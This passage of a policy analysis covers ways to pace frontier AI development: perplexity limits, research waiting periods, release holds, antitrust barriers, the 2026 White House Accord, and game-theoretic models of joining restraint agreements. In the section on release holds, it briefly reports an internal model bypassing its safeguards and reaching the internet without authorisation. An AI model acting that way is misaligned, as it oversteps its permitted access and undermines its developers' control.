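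Perplexity has an advantage over compute because a better algorithm lowers the score and so counts towards the limit. A developer can also monitor the score during training and stop before it falls below the limit. Perplexity goes out of date more slowly than ordinary tests, many of which become too easy within a couple of years.

Pachocki himself has four reservations about perplexity. Developers train on different data and use different evaluation texts, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity doesn't correspond to any task that people care about. It doesn't reflect improvements made after the main training phase, especially in step-by-step reasoning. And because part of any text is unpredictable, the best possible score is above 0, but nobody knows by how much. Near that minimum, a tiny improvement in the score could mean a large jump in ability.

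The third and most damaging reservation is that perplexity can miss most of a developer's progress. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in that time came from reasoning and other training that perplexity doesn't register. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go much below GPT-4's perplexity score, they could have kept the agreement and still built nearly all the models that followed until late 2025.

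Comparing scores is difficult too, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total score of 200. One divides the passage into 250 tokens and averages 0.80 per token, while the other divides it into 200 longer tokens and averages 1.00. A limit of 0.90 would make the first model illegal and allow the second. Engineers can fix this by dividing the total score by the number of characters instead. Choosing the test text is a harder problem, because OpenAI's scores come from its own internal code, which it presumably won't share with competitors, and a developer that wanted a worse score could train on less code.

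Small errors would matter a lot, because the whole improvement from the first ChatGPT to the model that produced new mathematics is 0.23. The gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is 0.08, the same as the gap between the mathematics model and the lower end of Pachocki's next range. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers the companies' scores not directly comparable, and that researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

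Perplexity might work for a short standstill alongside other tests, which is how OpenAI would use it. As a permanent limit, it has the same flaw as compute, because developers would have a strong incentive to improve whatever it doesn't measure.

### Making new models wait

Developers could also limit how they use their models in research. The danger is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little or no human involvement. AI already speeds up AI development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's own use of AI, according to Tech Trenches.

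During its experimental 14-day wait, Anthropic does not use a new frontier model for research to improve its successors. Once it has cleared the model for internal use, it may still use it for security, alignment (making AI do what its developers intend) and other safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

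According to Hot Air, Amodei wants a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days that an agency could extend substantially. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Safety work would probably get a narrow exemption from this wait too.

Researchers can keep using the old model during a wait, so how much the wait slows development depends on how much better the new model is. In a hypothetical example, the old model lets them work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, and the new one twice as fast. During a 90-day wait, they do 135 days' worth of work instead of 180. With the new model, they make up the missing 45 in about 23 days, so the wait delays the next generation by that long. A 14-day wait delays it by three and a half days.

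A wait delays research much more if the new model is a dramatic improvement. If the model let researchers work ten times as fast, a 90-day wait would delay them by about 76 days. A wait also limits how quickly generations of models can follow each other, if each depends on help from the one before. A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, and a 14-day wait about 26. So Amodei's longer wait could help against a runaway process, while Anthropic's 14 days would do little in either case.

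Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, calls even the proposed legal waits "too fast". According to Common Dreams, he says nothing in Amodei's plan would prevent a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The arithmetic supports his claim if new models improve only modestly on old ones.

Tech Trenches objects that no outsider can check Anthropic's 14 days and that the company decides what counts as safety work. Even an honest developer would find this hard to decide, because research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety work but also produces a better research assistant. A developer could also use an unfinished version of the model before the 14 days begin, or improve its models in steps so small that no new model counts as "significantly" more capable.

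*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests another way to restrain automated research, which starts with defining when it is likely to pose severe risks. Past that point, governments would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. This might slow development more than a wait would, but it needs an agreed measure of automation. Anthropic publishes its own measure, by which its Claude models "lead" 26% of its AI research and development, but the company is rating itself.

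A waiting period is probably the best candidate for the permanent restraint. A core developer could keep to it indefinitely and still train larger models, sell them and use them in research after the wait. The rule also doesn't depend on a compute limit that better algorithms would make obsolete. However, violations would be harder to detect because they would look like ordinary office work, whereas a training run over the permitted size at least occupies a data centre.

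### Holding back releases

Release is the easiest to observe, since a developer can't sell a model to the public without announcing it. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) argues for restraining release while letting research and investment continue. It compares this to medicine, where laboratories may develop dangerous compounds but can't sell them until they pass safety tests.

Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Even so, Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic launched two updated models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so a company can comply with a limit on its newest models and still have other models to sell.

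The comparison with medicine fails because a developer can use a model without releasing it, whereas an unsold drug stays in the laboratory. Business Standard reports that one of OpenAI's internal models bypassed its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet before the company's pause in September. A ban on release would not have prevented this, and it would not stop a developer from using its best model to build a better one.

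A ban on release might make the race worse. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities, and the ban would require them to do so. Developers could also make it unclear whether they had released a model by giving a "test version" to hundreds of selected customers.

A release limit makes most sense as a short addition to another commitment, to give outsiders time to prepare for what a new model can do. Investors would be very unlikely to accept a permanent limit. One might still be justified for publishing a model's weights, because a developer can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw a product. Members could agree never to publish the weights of models above some level of capability, though that would exclude companies whose business depends on publishing them.

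### Own level or common ceiling?

Developers also need to decide where the limit starts. Each could stop at the level it has already reached, or all could stop at the same level. Suppose the largest training runs of three developers, A, B and C, used 10^27, 5 × 10^26 and 10^26 FLOP respectively. The table shows the largest new training run each could carry out.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
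| **Each stops at its own level** | 10^27 | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 |
| **Common ceiling at A's level** | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |
| **Common ceiling of 10^25** | 10^25 | 10^25 | 10^25 |

The first rule favours A, which keeps its lead as long as everyone complies. C has little reason to sign an agreement that would keep it in last place. In 1972 the United States accepted fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union, but it had other advantages to make up for the difference, and C may have none.

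A common ceiling at A's level favours B and C, which can catch up while A stands still. Mathur reports that the leading American companies are often a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, so all three developers could be level after a two-year standstill. More companies could then build the most dangerous models, which may be less safe than leaving A alone in front, though C would be much more likely to join a common ceiling.

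The lowest ceiling also favours A, although it looks equally strict for everyone, provided developers may keep using the models they already have. Nobody could train a rival to A's best model until better algorithms made up for the missing compute. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10^24 FLOP would have this effect.

Freezing each developer at its own level also penalizes caution. A developer that has just postponed a training run to improve its security, as Anthropic has, would be stuck at a lower level than a rival that went ahead. Other developers would expect the freeze and hurry to finish their largest runs first. This baseline violates one of the principles that Fist and colleagues set for any government intervention, that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies. Using each developer's level on a date before negotiations began would remove the incentive to rush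 but would still penalize developers that had been careful earlier.

Having two tiers complicates the choice between a common ceiling and separate levels. If the leaders form the core group, a common ceiling lets the wider group catch up during the standstill and overtake them as soon as it ends. Separate levels would leave the core group ahead when the standstill ends, which might persuade leaders to join it. But a developer that is behind would be foolish to join the core group under separate levels, because they would keep it behind permanently. A compromise would let the other developers rise to a common ceiling slightly below the leader's level, so that the leader would keep a small advantage and the others would gain something by signing.

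## Who would sign: companies, governments or both

A developer can limit its own training runs, but it can't bind its rivals, and even agreeing with them on a shared limit is risky under American competition law. A government can bind every developer in its territory but has little power over those abroad. A tiered commitment could be a contract or pledge among companies, a national law, or a treaty whose member governments apply the limit to their own developers.

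| | Contract or pledge among companies | National law | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Whom it binds** | Companies that sign | Every developer the law covers, willing or not | Governments, which must then bind their developers |
| **Who can enforce it** | Other signatories, if a court will uphold the contract | Regulators and courts | Each government at home, and the other governments through inspections or sanctions |
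| **Chinese developers** | Only those that sign, presumably with Beijing's consent | American law reaches them through sales in the United States and purchases of American chips | China's government, if it joins |
| **Developers that publish weights** | Signatories can promise to stop publishing | The government can ban publication at home, but not downloads from abroad | Every member can ban publication, but outsiders can still publish |

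An agreement among companies is the quickest to reach, because a few chief executives could agree on a text without waiting for a legislature, but it also has the weakest enforcement.

### Four ways for companies to pause together

*Coordinated pausing* (2023) describes an early plan for how developers might jointly halt in response to a dangerous model. Alaga and Schuett wrote it while working at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

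Under the plan, developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops developing or releasing similar models. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models. The developer then contains the model, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer. Developers resume this work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

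Developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use. They can't do this once the weights are public, so Alaga and Schuett want participants not to publish the weights of frontier models at all.

The plan could take four legal forms. Developers could pause under public pressure without having promised to. They could sign a contract with each other that requires a pause. They could each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would tell all of them to pause when any one model failed. Or a government could require the tests and the pause by law.

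Alaga and Schuett left the hardest definitions open, including which models are "similar" and what result counts as a failure. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but nobody has defined "sufficiently", which makes the statement easier to agree with.

Coordinated pausing gives every participant the same duties, so it has no tiers, and a failed test triggers it rather than a required number of signatures. A tiered commitment could still use any of the same four legal forms, which carry very different legal risks.

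### Why stopping alone is legally safer

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the four forms under American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between companies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements by a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they usually treat agreements among competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output as illegal *per se*, meaning that the companies can't defend them by pointing to good effects. A promise not to develop or release certain models closely resembles an agreement to restrict output.

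| Form of pause | What makes developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| **Contract among developers** | Their promises to each other | High, and possibly illegal *per se* |
| **Shared auditor** | Separate contracts with the auditor | Considerable, though developers have a better defence |
| **Legal requirement** | A law or regulation | None for developers that comply |

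Separate contracts with an auditor don't remove the problem, because one company's failed test still reduces another company's output. Felstead thinks that an independent auditor and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason. The Supreme Court did so for American college sport, where teams must agree on some rules before they can play each other. This precedent doesn't help AI developers much, because they can sell AI without agreeing to limit it.

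AI developers might not win under the rule of reason either. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court held that the society couldn't defend the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would have to make a similar argument.

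An entry-into-force threshold makes the antitrust problem worse, because a written promise that depends on other developers' promises is clear evidence of an agreement. A developer that slows down on its own faces little antitrust risk, but it has less reason to do so because it has no assurance that its rivals will slow down too.

Companies would still face antitrust risk if a friendly administration promised not to prosecute, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, such as customers who say they paid more for worse AI, can also sue. Private plaintiffs can normally recover three times their losses. A court would also be unlikely to enforce an illegal agreement against a member that broke it.

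Felstead also points to OpenAI's charter, in which the company promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. OpenAI could probably stop competing without breaking the law if it acted alone, but helping the rival would require the rival's consent, which might turn the promise into an illegal agreement.

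A legal requirement to pause would resolve the antitrust question, because developers don't violate antitrust law by obeying another law. They can also lobby for such a requirement together, since American courts generally protect joint lobbying even when the companies would profit from the result.

An antitrust exemption would permit a joint limit without requiring one, so companies that refused to join could carry on, whereas a legal requirement could bind them too. Felstead suggests that Congress could model new legislation on existing laws that protect joint research and information sharing. The Defense Production Act is another starting point, as it already gives companies an antitrust defence for some voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. Regulators could publish guidance more quickly, and Anthropic asked for some in 2024, but guidance doesn't bind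 a court hearing a private lawsuit.

### A conditional pledge by researchers

Individual researchers could sign a conditional pledge without their employers. Under a 2026 proposal, they would stop advancing AI capabilities for a set number of months if enough of their peers at the leading companies pledged the same. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The idea came partly from biologists who agreed to halt research on "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

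The organisers would first ask researchers which terms they might accept. A website would then show how many people at each company had signed, without naming the companies, so that everyone could see when the threshold was near. The proposal lists seven employers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. It does not specify the threshold or the length of the stoppage.

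This proposal contains two parts of the tiered design, a temporary halt and a participation threshold, but no permanent tier. The threshold would need careful drafting. If it were a hypothetical 1,000 researchers in total, and 900 of them worked for the same two companies, the stoppage would mostly give the lead to the other five companies. Requiring a minimum share of the researchers at each company would prevent this, but one company with few willing researchers could then block the whole stoppage.

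Participants would also take serious personal risks. They could lose their jobs, and foreign researchers in the United States on an H-1B work visa would normally have only 60 days to find another sponsor. Researchers at Chinese companies might attract their government's attention. The organisers would have to confirm where each person worked without exposing anyone who signed. The pledge would also become less effective over time, because a walkout will matter less as AI systems do more of the research.

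### What developers promised in 2026

Many researchers have signed a statement, which is much easier than stopping work. *Pacing the Frontier*, signed by employees of AI developers, asks the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Their signatures amount to an informal endorsement from the top of several companies, but the statement doesn't commit any company to slow down. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added that he would like developers to start designing these mechanisms before the government gets involved.

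A few months earlier, in February 2026, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under its new safety policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Like an entry-into-force threshold, the new policy makes restraint depend on rivals, but it requires them to be far behind rather than to have agreed to stop. The leading American companies are usually too close together to meet that condition.

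In September, Amodei proposed his three steps, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. OpenAI later made the same commitment. thezvi calls this excellent but says neither company has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both responded favourably to the essay. Their responses were encouraging but don't commit either of them to a limit.

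OpenAI did halt training of its most capable models later that month. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards. Anthropic delayed training in November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

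Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and he has a point, because a developer with a three-month lead would lose nearly half of it by waiting that long. Anthropic's delay doesn't oblige Google to wait, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### The White House Accord sets no speed limit

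The closest thing to a joint commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it and presented it with President Donald Trump. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

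The Accord is one page long and voluntary. Its signatories promise four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological weapons. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the results. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises these layers as internal controls, audits and board oversight.

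The Accord does not limit the pace of development. A signatory with the required oversight can train a model of any size at any time and still comply.

Officials and the six companies met on 3 December to set dates. CNA (2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would put the controls in place by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" for their board committees to meet by then.

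Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method, so the companies can choose different ones. If all six hired the same auditor, they would have much of what Alaga and Schuett's shared-auditor plan needs, but they would still have no duty to pause when a model failed.

The next table compares the companies' commitments of 2026 with the tiered design.

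| Commitment | Who made it | How long it lasts | Must others join first? | Agreed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Policy on pausing (February)** | Anthropic | Until the company revises it | No, but rivals must be well behind | None |
| **Embedded evaluators (September)** | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Open-ended | No | None |
| **Training pause (September)** | OpenAI | Until OpenAI is confident in its safeguards | No | None |
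| **White House Accord (September)** | Six companies | Open-ended, with first deadlines in December and January | No | None |
| **Training delay (November)** | Anthropic | At least six weeks | No | None |

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Other laws might make some of these promises a little easier to enforce. For example, Anthropic's shares began trading in November, so investors could sue if the company misled them about its safety measures, but they couldn't make it keep a pledge it had openly withdrawn.

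The Accord allows for its measures to become law later. Until they do, a president's signature wouldn't protect a joint limit on AI development from antitrust claims. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had coordinated their purchases to raise petrol prices, even though the companies argued that government officials had known of the scheme and gone along with it.

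### Would the leaders be protecting themselves?

Critics suspect that a slowdown designed by leading companies would mostly benefit those companies. Hot Air accuses Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that are supposed to control it. It argues that the outside evaluators would come from organisations with financial and personal ties to Anthropic, and that his rules would hold back Anthropic's competitors.

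According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would keep newcomers out, and that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could block a model. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the reception of Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic as "chilly".

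Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make serious harm more likely, and he wants regulation. But he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially on the advice of Amodei, whose company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

Amodei has a conflict of interest, whatever his motives, and a rival could reasonably refuse to admit an evaluator with close ties to Anthropic. His plan partly addresses this by having government agencies do the testing or license the organisations that do it. The government could also assign evaluators at random and pay them from a fund to which all developers contribute. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but a start-up that outgrew the exemption would face the full cost just as it caught up with the leaders.

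In other ways, Amodei's proposals don't look much like regulatory capture. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by carelessness even if they have followed the rules. A company seeking protection would normally want a weak national law that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei also says, as quoted by thezvi, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

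Collusion is a different worry. If all the leading developers agreed to stop at the same point, each would save the cost of its next big training run and feel less pressure to improve its products or cut prices. The agreement could make AI safer and still raise their profits at their customers' expense.

Whether antitrust or regulatory capture is the greater worry depends on the form of the commitment. A contract binds only its members, so it can't stop a newcomer from passing the limit and is a poor tool for capture. But it lets competitors agree on how much to develop, which invites antitrust scrutiny. With a law, the government sets the limit, but newcomers are bound too, and the leading developers may have helped write it.

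Companies could show good faith by publishing the whole agreement, letting an outside body set the limit and forbidding members from discussing prices or customers with each other. The core group's members would accept a lasting disadvantage that outsiders could exploit, so that tier would be easier to defend than a two-year standstill by companies with 90% of the compute, which would look much more like a cartel.

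### A national law and a hostile White House

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to Amodei's second essay with "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better", according to Common Dreams. A law could bind reluctant American developers and punish violations. It would need no domestic participation threshold, because compliance would be mandatory.

The main obstacle in late 2026 is the White House. Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (His administration prefers to call AI "super intelligence", or SI.) He has also said "we have to be careful", but his policies have mostly favoured speed.

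In December 2025 President Trump signed an order meant to protect AI companies from differing state laws, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that in October 2026 he announced a Super Intelligence Force, whose purposes include keeping the United States ahead.

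Democrats won control of the next Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

These majorities aren't large enough to impose a limit that Trump opposes. Overriding his veto would take two thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone voted. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes to get through the Senate. And Democrats haven't settled on a plan. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take away some of their authority.

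The Sanders–Casar bill would go much further than Amodei's plan by banning superintelligence permanently. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that the bill "envisions comprehensive government control over AI and advanced computation". Opposition is unsurprising from a think tank that favours free markets, but the concern about government power would apply to milder laws too. To find and stop a forbidden training run, officials would need to know what is happening inside private data centres. A law that covered only the few developers above a high compute threshold would reduce this intrusion but not remove it.

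States may act sooner. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, and many of their candidates promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance. A single state could limit developers within its jurisdiction, but they might move training elsewhere, and the federal government might challenge the law.

Companies can respond to even a strict law with little more than paperwork. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's AI law and kept a separate policy for its actual decisions. A limit on training would need a regulator that could inspect records and stop a training run, because a large company can treat a modest fine as a business expense.

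American law can also pressure Chinese developers without their consent, mainly by controlling exports of advanced chips. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the United States will restrict such sales. It has licensed some, however, including sales of Nvidia's H200. Export controls can slow a Chinese developer, but they don't commit it to anything. They also don't prevent Americans from downloading a Chinese model whose weights are already online and running it on chips they own.

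### A treaty and the talks with China

Only an arrangement that includes China's government could reliably bind Chinese developers. For this reason, Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead their draft treaty. A treaty wouldn't bind companies directly, so each government would have to pass laws that did. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, for example, requires member governments to criminalize the activities it prohibits, both for everyone in their territory and for their own citizens abroad.

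A treaty could deal with published weights in the same way. Every member would ban its developers from publishing models above an agreed level, and might also ban websites in its territory from hosting them. This would work only if the countries with capable developers joined, because one outsider could supply everyone else.

The United States is a long way from proposing such a treaty. At a February 2026 summit in New Delhi, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of "the rejection of global governance", according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

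The US government has been more willing to talk to China alone. In September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei welcomed it, and it could be useful in an emergency. But agreeing to report incidents is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to slow AI development.

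Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. Both governments could honour these statements without cancelling any training runs.

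Chip exports complicate any further deal. Amodei's third step is for the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the export restrictions that hold China back. Beijing could see a standstill on those terms as a promise to stay behind. It would probably ask for more chips, a common ceiling that let its developers catch up, or both. Members of Congress, however, are pushing for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill.

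### Splitting the tiers between law and contract

The two tiers don't need the same legal form. For example, Congress could impose a two-year standstill on every frontier developer in the United States, which would expire unless Congress renewed it. Developers could also volunteer for the permanent restraint by registering a promise with a regulator. The same law would exempt these promises from antitrust claims and let the regulator punish any developer that broke one.

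To include China, the law could delay the standstill until the president certified that China had imposed an equivalent one, and China could attach the same condition to its own rules. This would work like a treaty that takes effect only once both countries have joined. It would be fragile, because either government could repeal its rules at any time, and a president hostile to the standstill could refuse to certify China's.

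Developers could still do some of the preparation without waiting for a willing president. They can lobby jointly for such a law. The Accord's six signatories should also soon have outside auditors, who could start by agreeing on how to count compute. Anything beyond that, such as a shared date for stopping, would need the exemption first.

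## Why a developer would join either tier, and why it might stay out

Unless a law forces it to join, a developer (or its government) will compare how it would fare inside and outside the agreement. Staying outside is often attractive because a hold-out benefits from whatever safety the others produce and keeps all the revenue from its own models.

### Treaties that have to enforce themselves

Economists have studied the choice to join or stay out mostly in environmental treaties. No court can make a country join a treaty or stay in one, so the treaty's terms have to give it a reason to do both. Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) calls such treaties self-enforcing. A treaty is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

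The FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency, works through one of Barrett's examples, in which ten identical countries can each pay to reduce a shared pollutant. Countries that join an agreement choose the reductions that are best for the group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

| Countries that sign | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | – | 3,800 |
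| **Two** | 4,000 | 4,600 |
| **Three** | 4,600 | 6,200 |
| **Four** | 5,600 | 8,600 |
| **All ten** | 20,000 | – |

Of the ten countries, at most three can sustain a treaty. A country that left a three-member treaty would get 4,600, the same as it gets by staying. In a four-member treaty, each country gets 5,600 but could get 6,200 by leaving while the other three carried on. All ten would do far better if they all signed, but a country that left while the other nine stayed would get even more, 32,600.

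When a country leaves a pollution treaty, the remaining members reduce their pollution by less, which punishes the country slightly. They won't punish it more heavily, because that would hurt them too. Barrett concluded that treaties can achieve little when many countries share a resource. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, he finds it depressing that cooperation is often hardest to sustain when it would bring the largest gains, because only harsh penalties would then deter free riders, and countries are often unwilling to impose them.

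One reply is that countries deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a cheat by refusing to cooperate later. Barrett objects that after someone cheats, the others would often rather renegotiate the agreement than carry out a punishment that also harms them. With three or more countries, full cooperation may then be impossible.

Some economists are less pessimistic. *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that the usual result, that only small groups are stable, depends on a few particular formulas, and that large groups can be stable under other assumptions about costs. *Endogenous minimum participation* (Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice, 2009) finds that countries may choose to require a minimum level of participation before an agreement takes effect, which can make a group of only some countries stable.

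AI developers also have the advantage of being few. Barrett expects small groups that deal with each other often to cooperate more easily. But he expects the most trouble when the gains from cheating are enormous, as they may be in AI.

### Eight equal developers

Suppose, as another invented example, that eight equal developers are considering a permanent restraint. Each developer that accepts it loses 1, and each acceptance adds safety worth 0.3 to all eight. If k developers accept, each of them gets 0.3k − 1 and each hold-out gets 0.3k.

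| Developers that restrain themselves | Each of them gets | Each hold-out gets |
|---|---|---|
| **One** | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| **Three** | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| **Four** | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| **Five** | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| **Seven** | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| **All eight** | 1.4 | – |

Four developers are the smallest group that gains from restraint, and without a threshold the group is likely to stop growing there. If one of the four left, the other three would lose by continuing, so they would abandon restraint too, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.2. A fifth developer has no such reason to join, because it gets 1.2 outside the group and only 0.5 inside. Every developer would prefer to be one of the four developers that stay out, and nothing in the example determines which four must restrain themselves.

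A threshold of eight solves this only if the developers would hold to it. Each would then have to choose between 1.4 with the agreement and 0 without it. But if one refused, the other seven could drop the threshold, go ahead and still get 1.1 each, while the one that refused would get 2.1. A developer that expects them to do this will refuse.

*International Climate Change Agreements*, from the UN's climate science panel (the IPCC), raises the same doubt about environmental treaties. It says that in the vast majority of cases, countries can't credibly threaten to do nothing unless enough others join. Most treaties also end up with more parties than their thresholds require, so the threshold can't be what persuaded the later ones, though it may still help countries coordinate. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025) treats thresholds as a way to deal with uncertainty about whether other states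 will cooperate. A threshold would therefore be useful to AI developers in a trust game, where each is willing to slow down if the others do.

### Adding the standstill

Suppose developers can instead accept a temporary standstill, which reduces a developer's own payoff by 0.4 and is worth 0.12 to everyone. If four choose each tier, everyone receives 4 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.12, or 1.68. After subtracting what each gives up, core group members keep 0.68 each and wider group members keep 1.28. The eight developers get 7.84 in total, compared with 5.6 if only the core group restrains itself and 11.2 if all eight do so permanently.

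A wider group member that leaves saves 0.4 and loses only the 0.12 it gained from its own standstill. It gets 1.56 if the others carry on, but 0 if the whole agreement collapses. Its decision depends on how likely it thinks a collapse is. The last column below shows the probability of collapse above which staying gives it a higher average payoff than leaving.

| | If it stays | If it leaves and the others carry on | Chance of collapse that would keep it in |
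|---|---|---|---|
| **Any developer, if all eight accept the permanent restraint** | 1.40 | 2.10 | 33% |
| **Core group member, with two tiers** | 0.68 | 1.38 | 51% |
| **Wider group member, with two tiers** | 1.28 | 1.56 | 18% |

The standstill makes it much easier to keep reluctant developers in the agreement, but core group members now have the strongest reason to leave. They don't have to leave completely, since one that moved to the wider group would get 1.10 if the others carried on.

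A threshold of eight would mean that the agreement ended if any developer left, but this isn't believable because the other seven would still gain by carrying on. A more believable arrangement would let each tier fail separately. If one of the four developers in the wider group left, the other three would lose 0.04 each by continuing to stand still, so they would probably quit too. The core group would continue, because its members would still gain 0.2 each. The developer that left would then get 1.20, less than the 1.28 it gave up. If a core group member left and the other three quit, it would get only 0.48 from the wider group's standstill, instead of 0.68.

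The others could easily undo this. Each core group member would lose 0.36 if the three remaining wider group members stopped, so the core group would pay those three a little to continue. The developer thinking of leaving would expect that payment, and so would leave. This is Barrett's problem with renegotiation, in which members have less to fear from leaving an agreement when the others are better at rescuing it.

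Something like this happened with the Kyoto Protocol. After the United States announced that it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for the carbon their forests absorb, according to *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008). Granting this credit kept both countries in the agreement but reduced what it achieved.

These simplified payoffs assume that each developer's restraint is equally valuable, although the largest developer's would probably matter most. They also assume that safety improves steadily as more developers join. If a single racing developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint by the other seven might add very little safety. The seven would then have good reason to abandon restraint if one refused, which would make their threat to do so believable but would also let one stubborn developer end the agreement.

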